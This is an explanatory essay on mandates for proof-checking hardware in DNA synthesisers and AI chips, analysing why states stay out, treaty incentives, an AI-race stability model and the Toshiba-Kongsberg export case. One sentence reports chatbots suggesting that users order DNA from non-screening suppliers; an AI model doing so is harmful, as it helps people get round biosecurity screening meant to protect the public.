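# Certified-hardware mandates and the countries that do not adopt them

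## Proof-checking devices and the problem of states that do not adopt them

A proof-checking device is a machine whose secure hardware permits an action only after checking a proof or signature showing that it meets a set specification. The machine could be a drone, a DNA synthesiser or an AI accelerator (a chip that trains and runs AI models). The idea comes from AI safety research, where some authors doubt that anyone will be able to trust the most capable AI systems or all of their users. They would build the safeguard into the equipment, because an AI system or a terrorist needs equipment to do large-scale physical harm.

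Some proposals would make such hardware compulsory. Under a certified-hardware regime, laws or agreements would let companies make and sell covered devices, and customers use them, only if the devices contain an approved proof-checking mechanism. The rules would bind people and firms in participating states, meaning those that adopt the mandate and enforce it on their territory. A non-participating state may oppose the mandate, ignore it or lack the means to enforce it, but the reason makes little difference to a neighbour worried about an engineered virus.

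### One request through a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA to order. Laboratories have long bought custom DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders and customers before shipping. A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make the DNA itself, without that screening by the company, and within a few years such machines may be able to make large parts of a viral genome. *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) gives a preliminary design for a benchtop synthesiser that would run only with permission.

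When a researcher enters a sequence, the synthesiser first needs evidence that the sequence matches no known hazard. This evidence can come from an outside screening service or from the machine's own "guarantee processor", a separate chip that holds an approved screening program and a signed database of hazards. Either source produces a small bundle of data containing a hash of the sequence (a kind of fingerprint that identifies the sequence without disclosing it) and a signed statement that the sequence passed under a particular policy.

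The guarantee processor sends this bundle, called the attached proof, to a regulator along with the machine's identity number and a new random number. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. The regulator verifies the evidence and may ask for more, such as a certificate from the operator's biosafety office or an estimate of the machine's location based on how long a signal takes to reach it and return. If everything is in order, the regulator signs the request.

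The guarantee processor then verifies the signature and computes the hash again from the sequence that the machine is about to make. Without this second computation, an operator could get approval for a harmless sequence and make a different one. The machine starts synthesis only if the signature is valid and the hashes match. A laboratory without a network connection could store a few approvals in advance, each for one sequence and with a strict expiry time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar guarantee processor for AI accelerators, in a tamper-resistant enclosure.

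The screening half of this design already exists. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, built SecureDNA, a free service that compares stretches of 30 or more base pairs with a hazard database and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". The result is advisory for DNA companies but binding on benchtop machines. Scientists who legitimately need dangerous sequences can attach an exemption token signed by their biosafety officer. The team ran the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. A $50 computer can run the software on a benchtop machine, so cost alone gives governments little reason not to adopt it. But Baum and colleagues concede that any synthesiser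 without a hardware lock can be used without the protocol, and that no software can prevent this.

### Proof-carrying code, provable contracts and compliant hardware

The general idea predates its application to DNA. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed a way for an operating system's kernel, the program at its core, to safely run code from a stranger. The kernel publishes a safety policy, the stranger supplies the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the code. Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the computer running the code needs neither cryptography nor any outside party to do this. The method relies on proofs being easy to check, even when they are very hard to find.

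Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, extended the idea from software to physical equipment. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Steve Omohundro runs a research company, Beneficial AI Research. They expect AI to find proofs that no human could, while people need to trust only the checker, which can be very short; they cite one of 300 lines. Their main terms are these:

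- Proof-carrying code is software that complies with a formal specification and carries within it a mathematical proof of that compliance.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that controls an action by checking, before the action happens, that it complies with a formal specification.
- Provably compliant hardware is physical hardware whose operation a provable contract governs. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aircraft that cannot fly into buildings and a graphics chip that runs nothing except proof-carrying code.

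A provable contract in this sense may check cryptographic signatures as well as full mathematical proofs, so the synthesiser described above qualifies. A formal proof can be checked without trusting its author, so it is as good from a hostile country as from a friendly one. The reliability of a signature depends on the signer being honest and the signing key staying secret, so any regime that relies on signatures needs states to agree on whose signatures count. In SecureDNA, the chain of certificates starts with a foundation in Switzerland and runs through national biosafety authorities to local officers and laboratories.

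A proof shows only that an action meets the specification, so the guarantee is worthless if the specification is bad. For DNA, the working specification is a list of known hazards and their predicted variants, which falls well short of a mathematical definition of harmless DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that designing the terms of contracts will take enormous work, and they suggest starting with properties that are easier to state, such as a rule that nobody enters a computer system without valid credentials.

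### What the proposal leaves unsaid

Tegmark and Omohundro call for "a global industry standard" for provably compliant hardware and the operating systems that run on it. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make those chips and the supply chains behind them. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code that has a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro's model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they market it, but whose authority covers only the US market.

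They do not discuss a state that declines the standard. They propose no treaty, inspection or trade rule that would bring such a state in, and do not ask what happens if it builds its own chips or synthesisers. The closest they come is to suggest features for compliant hardware. A device could contain a positioning module and rules about where it may operate, which they say could guarantee non-proliferation, or it could need a steady supply of expiring digital tokens, so that the issuer could shut it down remotely. These features would help with a certified device that ends up in the wrong country, but not with a device built without them.

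The omission matters because Tegmark and Omohundro claim so much for the approach. In their account, compliance does not depend on fear of a court, because a violation would be physically impossible. But this is true everywhere only if every relevant device is compliant. They borrow a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. They argue that provable safeguards could stop the attack at every stage: in the design software, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drone. With partial adoption, the attackers can carry out each stage wherever the check is missing. Several layers of protection still help, particularly against a group that cannot easily travel or buy abroad, but attackers may be able to avoid more than one layer by operating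 in a country that has not adopted the checks.

Omohundro returned to the subject in 2025 in *Regulating AGI*, which describes the same sequence of steps. A participant proposes an action and attaches a proof, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof is valid. Omohundro adds a partial answer about other countries, arguing that provable contracts can obtain trusted results from untrusted AI on untrusted hardware in "untrusted countries". A participating state could send out a precisely stated problem and accept the solution only with a proof that it is correct. This advantage follows from the property of proofs that Necula identified. It lets a participating state safely accept solutions from a non-participating one, but it does not control what the non-participating state does with its own machines, and the essay does not address states that refuse to participate.

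Omohundro acknowledges that control is difficult. People with free access to untracked computers can run and modify whatever models they like, nobody can police the whole open internet, and a device is much harder to secure once an adversary physically holds it. He replies that harm usually comes from what a model does in the world, so the checks can be placed where the model acts. Drone makers could block control by AI systems that lack a reliable record of their origin, and social media sites and email providers could refuse models and AI-generated content without such a record. This shifts the burden to gatekeepers inside participating states, and it works for harms that must pass through a gatekeeper.

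### A mandate with gaps inside one country

The closest thing to a real mandate for proof-checking devices is the US national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that the policy requires benchtop synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

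The rule binds only those who take federal money for life sciences research. A privately funded laboratory may buy a synthesiser with no such lock, and NTI observes that a supplier serving only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports two further objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University: the policy applies only within the United States, and it covers new synthesisers but not the many already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Even a willing government with strong powers over its grantees has therefore begun with partial coverage.

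### Four routes of leakage

Leakage occurs when a regime loses any of its effect because goods, activity or harm pass through places it does not cover. It can happen in four ways, and a measure that blocks one may not affect the others.

A laboratory in a participating state might import an uncertified synthesiser, one without a guarantee processor, perhaps under a customs description that attracts no attention. Border checks and rules on sale are the obvious remedy.

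People abroad can misuse controlled parts or certified devices after they are exported. A dealer might lawfully buy a certified synthesiser and resell it to a workshop that has months to defeat the lock. This is diversion, the movement of a controlled good to a buyer, place or use that its licence does not allow. In Srimokla and Petrie's design, the regulator could withhold its signature from a machine in a restricted location, and the machine's stored approvals would run out. But the design aims to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams, and Srimokla and Petrie say it is not secure against well-resourced state actors.

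Activity can also move abroad, with or without the people who direct it. A company that cannot get approval to train an AI model at home might rent uncertified accelerators in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. This is called remote access, and no hardware crosses the border. The DNA trade is a simpler case, since a customer can order from a foreign firm that does not screen. Baum and colleagues note that chatbots have suggested ordering from companies outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily.

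Harm can also cross the border without any device crossing it. Someone could make a virus on an uncertified synthesiser in a non-participating state, people there could fall ill, and travellers could carry the infection abroad. Participating states would have had no chance to stop this by seizing a machine or refusing an order.

### How much adoption is enough, and for which devices?

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, set a target that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop devices should screen both orders and customers. Measured by volume instead of by company, screening may have reached about that level some time ago, since Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that consortium members monitor 80% of global DNA synthesis. Baum and colleagues still consider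 screening an unsolved problem.

The percentage of companies that screen is a poor measure of protection. If exactly 80% screen, an attacker who sends the same order to five companies at random has about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one that does not (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), though each refused order risks a report to the police. An attacker who knows which companies do not screen needs only one order. Monrad and colleagues therefore add a condition of "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor should not be able to tell easily which providers might let an order through. This condition is harder to meet between states than between companies, because laws are public and anyone can look up which countries have no mandate. Some firms in those countries may still screen, from conscience or for commercial reasons. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection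 point*, suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty.

How many states need to take part probably differs from device to device. A drone has to be near its target, so a state that controls the drones on its own territory may gain a good deal even if its neighbours do nothing. Training a very large AI model takes many accelerators, so a regime might tolerate the loss of a few, although Omohundro warns that small models able to run on consumer hardware are much harder to regulate. A single synthesiser in the wrong hands might be enough to cause a pandemic. Srimokla and Petrie write that their own design is "only relevant if regulated devices become the easiest available option". Whether that condition can hold while some states stay out depends on how easily buyers find another supplier, how well participating states police their borders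 and what outsiders gain by joining. States have already tried partial controls on machine tools, diamonds, refrigerants and ships, with very uneven results.

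## Why states stay out, and when an agreement holds without them

No court can make a state adopt a certified-hardware mandate. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and most treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the premise that no third party can enforce an agreement, so it lasts only as long as each member does better inside it than outside.

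Joining is often not in a state's interest because it can free-ride, which means benefiting from other countries' compliance without complying itself. Suppose most countries lock their DNA synthesisers. A country that leaves its own machines unlocked still faces a lower risk of an engineered pandemic from abroad, and its laboratories avoid the expense and delay of getting each sequence approved. Its government may therefore stay out even if it wants every other country to adopt the mandate.

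### A stable group of four

Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this theory to infectious disease and explains that such a group holds together because its members do more as it grows. A state that joins therefore gets extra effort from the others in return, and a state that leaves loses some of their effort.

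An example with invented numbers shows how such an agreement works and how little it may achieve. Suppose there are 195 states, and adopting the mandate costs a state 1 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A state acting alone would lose 0.7 by adopting, so it does not adopt. Members of a group, however, choose what is best for the group as a whole. In a group of three, each adoption brings the members a total benefit of 0.9, which is less than its cost, so they do not adopt, but in a group of four the total is 1.2, so they do.

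| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody adopts) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 195 | 57.5 | – | 58.2 |

A group of four passes both tests. If one member leaves, adoption is no longer worthwhile for the other three, so they stop and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.2 to zero. An outsider already gets 1.2 without adopting and would get only 0.5 as a fifth member. A group of five fails because any member can leave and get 1.2 instead of 0.5 while the other four continue. The stable size is 1/0.3 (3.33) rounded up to a whole number, however many states there are. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, get a stable group of three in the same way when contributing costs 5 and each contribution gives everyone 2.

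Four adopters out of 195 achieve about 2% of the gain from universal adoption. A bigger group can be stable only when there is less to gain. If the benefit to each state were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the group would have 20 members, whose benefits would only just cover their costs. Barrett similarly concluded from his models that when many countries share a resource, agreements can achieve little more than the countries would separately.

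The example treats all states as equal, but a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own actions and may adopt a mandate by itself, as the United States has done for federally funded DNA work. For carbon emissions, Nordhaus (2015) estimated in *Climate Clubs* that if each country acts only in its own interest, the average carbon price would be about 12% of the price that is best for the world. The example also assumes that three members would repeal the mandate if the fourth left. Governments that had already changed their laws and equipped their laboratories might well keep it, and a member would then gain by leaving even a group of four.

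### Trade penalties and the tipping point

Members can make joining more attractive with a trade restriction on non-parties, which forbids members to trade the covered goods with states outside the agreement. Suppose an outsider loses 0.02 for every member that restricts trade with it. Joining still has a net cost of 0.7 (the cost of 1, less the 0.3 that a state gets from its own adoption), but it now saves 0.02 times the number of members. The two amounts are equal at 35 members, which is the participation threshold in this example. With more members than that, every remaining state gains by joining, and the group grows until it includes all of them. With fewer, the penalty is too weak, and the group shrinks back to four.

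Real states would not all join once membership reached the same number. A country that sells most of its exports to the United States and the European Union might join as soon as those two adopted the mandate, while one that hardly trades with members might never join. The effect also depends on which goods the ban covers. A ban limited to synthesisers is a much more serious threat to a country that has to import them than to one that makes its own.

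The figure of 35 also assumes that members lose nothing by restricting trade and that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg found that when outsiders retaliate in kind, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. If each side loses 0.02 for every trading relationship that breaks down, the tipping point in the example rises from 35 members to 115. An outright ban can have the same effect without retaliation, because members also lose the trade.

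Before an agreement reaches its tipping point, early members bear costs while most states remain outside. A minimum-participation clause avoids this by binding nobody until a set number of states have signed. If the drafters set that number at or just above the tipping point, signing carries no risk, because signatories owe nothing if too few states sign, and the remaining states will want to follow if enough do. The ozone treaty combined such a clause with a ban on trade with outsiders.

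A minimum-participation clause is much less effective without a penalty. Drafters could declare that the mandate lapses unless 100 states adopt it, hoping that each of the 100 will see its membership as essential. But if one dropped out, the other 99 would still be better off going ahead, and the state that left could count on them to do so.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the trade link and the clause on 400 students in Germany, playing in groups of five. The students handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to keep their money, and the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. In one version, any single player could link trade payoffs to contributions for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to reach the tipping point, and those who voted for it then had to contribute.

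When trade was worth a lot and the tipping point was three players out of five, 19 of 20 groups tried the link in each version. Fifteen of the 19 succeeded when one player could impose the link, and nearly all did when it needed a vote. When trade was worth less and the tipping point was four, every group tried the link if one player could impose it, but fewer than half succeeded. When it needed a vote, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. A clause of this kind therefore reduces the chance of a failed start, but it also means that some agreements never start.

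### A mandate as a technical standard

Some standards can reach a tipping point without penalties, because they become more useful as others adopt them. A hardware mandate could be one of these. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that certified chips used for AI research could block the transfer of advanced models to chips whose firmware cannot be verified. Countries outside the agreement would then miss out on more as more of the world's AI work took place on certified chips.

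Governments may still prefer a looser arrangement that would benefit them more if everyone kept to it. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) let groups of five students vote on which of two games to play. The first was an ordinary prisoners' dilemma, in which the group does best if all contribute but each player gains by holding back. The second was a tipping game, in which each player does better by contributing once enough others contribute. Each group voted four times and played five rounds after each vote.

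When full cooperation paid the same in both games, all 20 groups had chosen the tipping game by the second vote. In another 20 groups, full cooperation paid slightly less in the tipping game than in the prisoners' dilemma, 8 tokens a round against 10. All of these groups began with the prisoners' dilemma, and half never left it, although the average share of players contributing in that game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. Groups that switched soon reached full contribution and earned more. A strict hardware standard costs more than voluntary screening that everyone honours, so states could make the same mistake and keep choosing voluntary screening.

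### Paying states to join

Members could also pay outsiders to join. In the example, the four members together gain 1.2 if a fifth state adopts the mandate, and that state loses 0.7 by joining. They could compensate it in full and have 0.5 left over. But once five states have adopted the mandate, each of the original four would do better to leave and let the others pay. Side payments therefore enlarge a group only if the payers have some other reason to stay.

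Dividing the money also causes problems. Nordhaus imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 by majority vote. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them can then vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a majority can overturn every later division in the same way. Nordhaus therefore leaves payments out of his climate proposal. By contrast, *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes refunds that would give states a continuing reason to join, stay and comply.

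Nordhaus would exempt very poor countries from joining until their incomes reached some threshold. Such an exemption does limited damage in climate policy because a poor country's emissions are usually small. For DNA synthesisers, it would leave unlocked machines in the countries least able to supervise them, so paying for certified equipment there looks like the better choice.

### The climate club

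Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club is the best-known attempt to design an agreement around these incentives. Members would each keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. The tariff would cover all goods, whatever their carbon content, because its purpose is to make countries join.

He tested 44 versions of the club in a model with 15 regions, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne with tariffs from 0% to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

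In one of his examples, the carbon price is $25 and all other rich countries are in the club. The United States would gain $8.2 billion a year by staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year by joining if the tariff were 4%. Much of the gain from joining would come from the tariffs the United States would charge on countries still outside, so the incentive to join would shrink as more countries joined.

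The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with the price while the harm from the tariff stays the same. The burden of joining probably varies between hardware mandates too. Screening on a synthesiser is cheap, so a modest penalty might persuade most states to require it. A rule that stops a government from training advanced AI models without approval from abroad would be a far greater burden for some governments, and tariffs of a few per cent are unlikely to persuade them to accept it.

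Participation in the model was also uneven. In the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time, the United States 70%, China and Russia 63% and South Africa 45%. Countries with cheap ways to cut emissions and a large share of trade were most likely to join. Those that stayed out often had the most carbon-intensive production, so their membership would have mattered a good deal.

All these results depend on outsiders not retaliating against the tariffs. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg answer that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, since governments refrain from imposing tariffs mainly because they expect retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus calls the club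 an idealised blueprint and says its dangers to the trading system could outweigh its benefits.

### When fear of disaster is enough

A hardware mandate might hold without penalties if states fear that too much uncertified hardware will lead to catastrophe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether the threat of a shared loss makes people cooperate, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap tokens at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every token contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If a group contributed fewer than 150 tokens, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students announced a target for the group and a pledge for themselves, neither of them binding.

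Of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight avoided the loss. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss avoided it. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. They learned the exact number from a computerised spinning wheel after they had contributed. These groups contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, and all 20 suffered the loss, 16 of them because they had not even reached 100. Most of their members also contributed less than they had pledged, which hardly anyone did in the groups that knew the threshold.

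Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the experiment with 500 students and several degrees of uncertainty. Once a group is inside the uncertain range, each additional expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95 and reduces the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. In theory, buying the chip is therefore worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

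The students behaved much as predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss.

Students playing for a few euros may not behave like governments, and they contributed more than the theory predicts even in the hopeless cases. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and concludes that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. But the uncertainty about hardware is very wide. Nobody knows how many uncertified accelerators it would take to train a dangerous model, and the number keeps changing as algorithms improve. Fear of catastrophe may persuade states to act, but they will probably do less than safety requires.

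The first experiment also suggests that small holdouts can make an agreement fail. Two groups failed despite knowing the threshold, in each case because one player contributed far less than promised.

### Two blocs in an AI race

Aarne and Petrie apply the same kind of reasoning to AI chips. Their model has two equal blocs that have already agreed to limit AI development with secure hardware. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. When one bloc detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race for a decisive lead in AI. The model uses these quantities:

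- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with that 1.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which is worth 0. Losing the race is also worth 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the bloc which breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

The agreement is stable if breaking it is worth less than keeping it:

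U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) because they think governments want more power but value it less than what they already have. For P(doom) they suggest at least 0.1. The median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, and an uncontrolled race should be riskier than the average future. With values of 1.5 and 0.1, the agreement holds as long as P(W|D) is below 0.74. A bloc would therefore need about three-to-one odds of winning to make cheating worthwhile, and Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep the odds much closer to even.

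They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), but this does not follow from their inequality. Even a bloc that is certain to win will keep the agreement if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is less than 1, so P(doom) has to be greater than 1 − 1/U(W). The two expressions are equal only when U(W) is 2. Below 2, their condition requires a higher P(doom) than necessary, and above 2, cooperation may not be stable even when the condition is met. If U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 0.3, for example, their condition is met, but under the inequality any bloc with more than a 36% chance of winning gains by cheating. The error does not affect the limit of 0.74, which comes directly from the inequality.

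Other assumptions do affect the limit. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.68. They also note that hardware locks could make an agreement less stable than inspection alone would, because a bloc that found a way round the locks would be racing a rival whose chips were still locked. A bloc that is already ahead may not join. With an 80% chance of winning, it would join only if it put P(doom) above about 17% or if the other side offered concessions.

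The model does not cover a small state that never signed. Such a state has almost no chance of winning an AI race, so the inequality implies that it would cooperate. It would probably stay out for commercial reasons, such as renting uncertified chips to foreign customers. The punishment in the model would not deter it, since neither bloc would abandon a valuable agreement over one small data centre.

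Small holdouts could still weaken the agreement between the large blocs. A bloc might hide a forbidden project in a non-participating state, where inspectors have no right to go. This would slow detection and raise the bloc's chance of winning. Accidents and attacks from such states would also make the agreement less valuable to its members. If its value fell from 1 to 0.9, the limit on P(W|D) would fall from 0.74 to 0.67.

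Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but that this would probably not stop a regime from governing the most powerful models. That is reasonable for devices that are dangerous only in large numbers, but not for synthesisers. A model of two equal blocs is no guide to persuading a country with a single unlocked machine to join.

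## CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. Its members were the United States, Canada, Japan and most of the European countries in NATO. It had 16 members by September 1987, according to a Reagan administration statement held by the Reagan Library (1987), and 17 by the end of 1993.

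CoCom controlled exports and did not require safeguards inside machines, but it faced the same difficulty as a certified-hardware regime, because some capable suppliers stayed outside. Companies in member states could also undermine it, a problem that the theory of participation tends to overlook. In CoCom's best-known failure, companies in two member states sold propeller-cutting machines to a Leningrad shipyard.

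### Unanimous decisions, national enforcement

CoCom kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. An industrial product could be listed because it was used mainly to make weapons, because it contained know-how that would help to make them, or because the Soviet bloc lacked it and would struggle to catch up. The lists were secret, though exporters could work out much of their content from the national lists that members published.

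Every member had to agree before CoCom could list a product or grant an exception for a particular sale of the more sensitive goods, so any member could veto another's export of those goods. But Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes the arrangement as a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty bound the members, CoCom had no penalties for those that ignored its decisions, and each government chose whether to bring a sale to the committee.

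In a 1976 case, the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then asked CoCom for an exception because similar presses were available from France. The French had exported their presses without consulting CoCom, which turned down the American request because France had never admitted to the sales. Cyril Bath had followed the procedure but lost the order, even though the Soviet Union already had similar presses from France.

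Each member's customs service and police were responsible for enforcement, and some members had very few staff for it. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences in 1987, while the US Department of Commerce had 488 in its licensing office alone. CoCom itself had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

The controls also cost some members more than others. Trade with the East accounted for 1.7% of American exports, but 2% to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. In 1951 Congress tried to change the allies' incentives with the Battle Act, which denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the bloc. By the 1970s the United States was overlooking its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure would break up the committee.

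### Eight machines for a Leningrad shipyard

In late 1979 or early 1980, the Soviet foreign trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to buy machines that could cut large ship propellers automatically. Wako Koeki found a willing supplier in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. A much larger trading house, C. Itoh, then took over the negotiations because Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of export officials, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Olav Wicken, 1988). Wicken, a historian, reconstructed the deal from published sources for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies.

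Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. The machines could move along or around nine axes at once, which let them cut the complicated curves of an advanced propeller. The Soviet buyers insisted that the numerical controllers, the computers that guide such machines, come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer. Kongsberg signed a contract worth around $2 million in April 1981.

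CoCom's rules barred members from selling the bloc any controller that could control more than two axes at once or that had a programmable computer. Kongsberg had developed a model, the NC2000, to meet these limits. It told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was exporting this model, but supplied a version that could control nine axes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry that it was sending a different, two-axis machine to help improve an electric power utility in Leningrad. Officials in both countries approved the exports.

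Neither country's customs service was equipped to compare the machines with the paperwork. The second hash check in the DNA synthesiser design is meant to catch this kind of substitution, but CoCom's licences included no such check.

The Christian Science Monitor gave a slightly different account in 1987, in which the companies downgraded the machines for export and Kongsberg employees reversed the downgrade in Leningrad. If that account is right, the case is even closer to a certified device. A technical limit offers little protection when the manufacturer can remove it and has a commercial reason to do so, so a hardware mandate would have to guard against manufacturers as well as their customers.

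The four machines arrived in 1983 and early 1984. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to Leningrad to install them at the Baltic shipyard, which built naval vessels, and to train its staff. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines. All eight were working by late 1984, and no Western government seems to have noticed until the following year.

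In December 1985 Hitori Kumagai, the former Moscow representative of Wako Koeki, described the sale in a letter to CoCom. Japanese officials said that Kumagai had first demanded money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the story together from clues. The United States investigated during 1986 and informed Norway in January 1987, and a Detroit newspaper made the affair public that April.

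### Penalties in Japan, Norway and the United States

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees. The company's president resigned, as did the chairman and president of the parent group, although the parent denied knowledge of the sale. The government raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and promised to more than double the number of inspectors from 34.

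*The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) estimates that the one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million. That is over three times what the company charged for all eight machines, so the punishment was severe enough to deter a firm that expected to be caught. But Toshiba Machine had little reason to expect that. According to the Japanese account, the sale was discovered only because an insider wrote a letter.

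Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and reviewed every export licence that Kongsberg had received since 1970. Prosecutors at first charged only the British sales manager who had signed the licence application, which annoyed American politicians who were sure that others had known. Wicken explains that breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in Norway, but giving false information to the trade ministry was. The police could not find anyone else to charge with that offence in the first round of their investigation, but they charged three people after the second. The government proposed a new export law with higher penalties and a limitation period of ten years instead of two.

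The reaction in Washington was much fiercer. Ten members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted 78 to 19 against permanently banning the two companies' products, but approved an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would ban their imports for two to five years and bar both companies from federal contracts. Congress included the Garn amendment in its 1988 trade act.

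The Reagan administration opposed these sanctions because it feared that other countries would retaliate, and that allies would be less willing to take part in CoCom if the United States alone decided who had broken the rules and how to punish them. Large American companies also lobbied against the import ban because they relied on Toshiba's products. Apple, for example, bought the printer for its desktop publishing system from Toshiba and had no other supplier.

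The ban would also have penalized the two companies very unevenly. Toshiba sold more than $2 billion of goods a year in the United States, while Kongsberg sold almost nothing there apart from missiles for the US Navy. As with the trade restrictions in the previous section, the threat was strongest against the party with the most trade to lose, which is not necessarily the one that did the most harm.

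### Were the machines responsible for quieter submarines?

American critics of the sale said it had transformed the Soviet submarine fleet. Western navies found submarines mainly by listening for them, and by the mid-1980s the newest Soviet boats were much harder to hear. One Pentagon official estimated the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of work on propellers and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new anti-submarine defences. Senator Jesse Helms said the range at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to ten. Other estimates of the damage, collected by King's College London, run from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to establish the actual cost.

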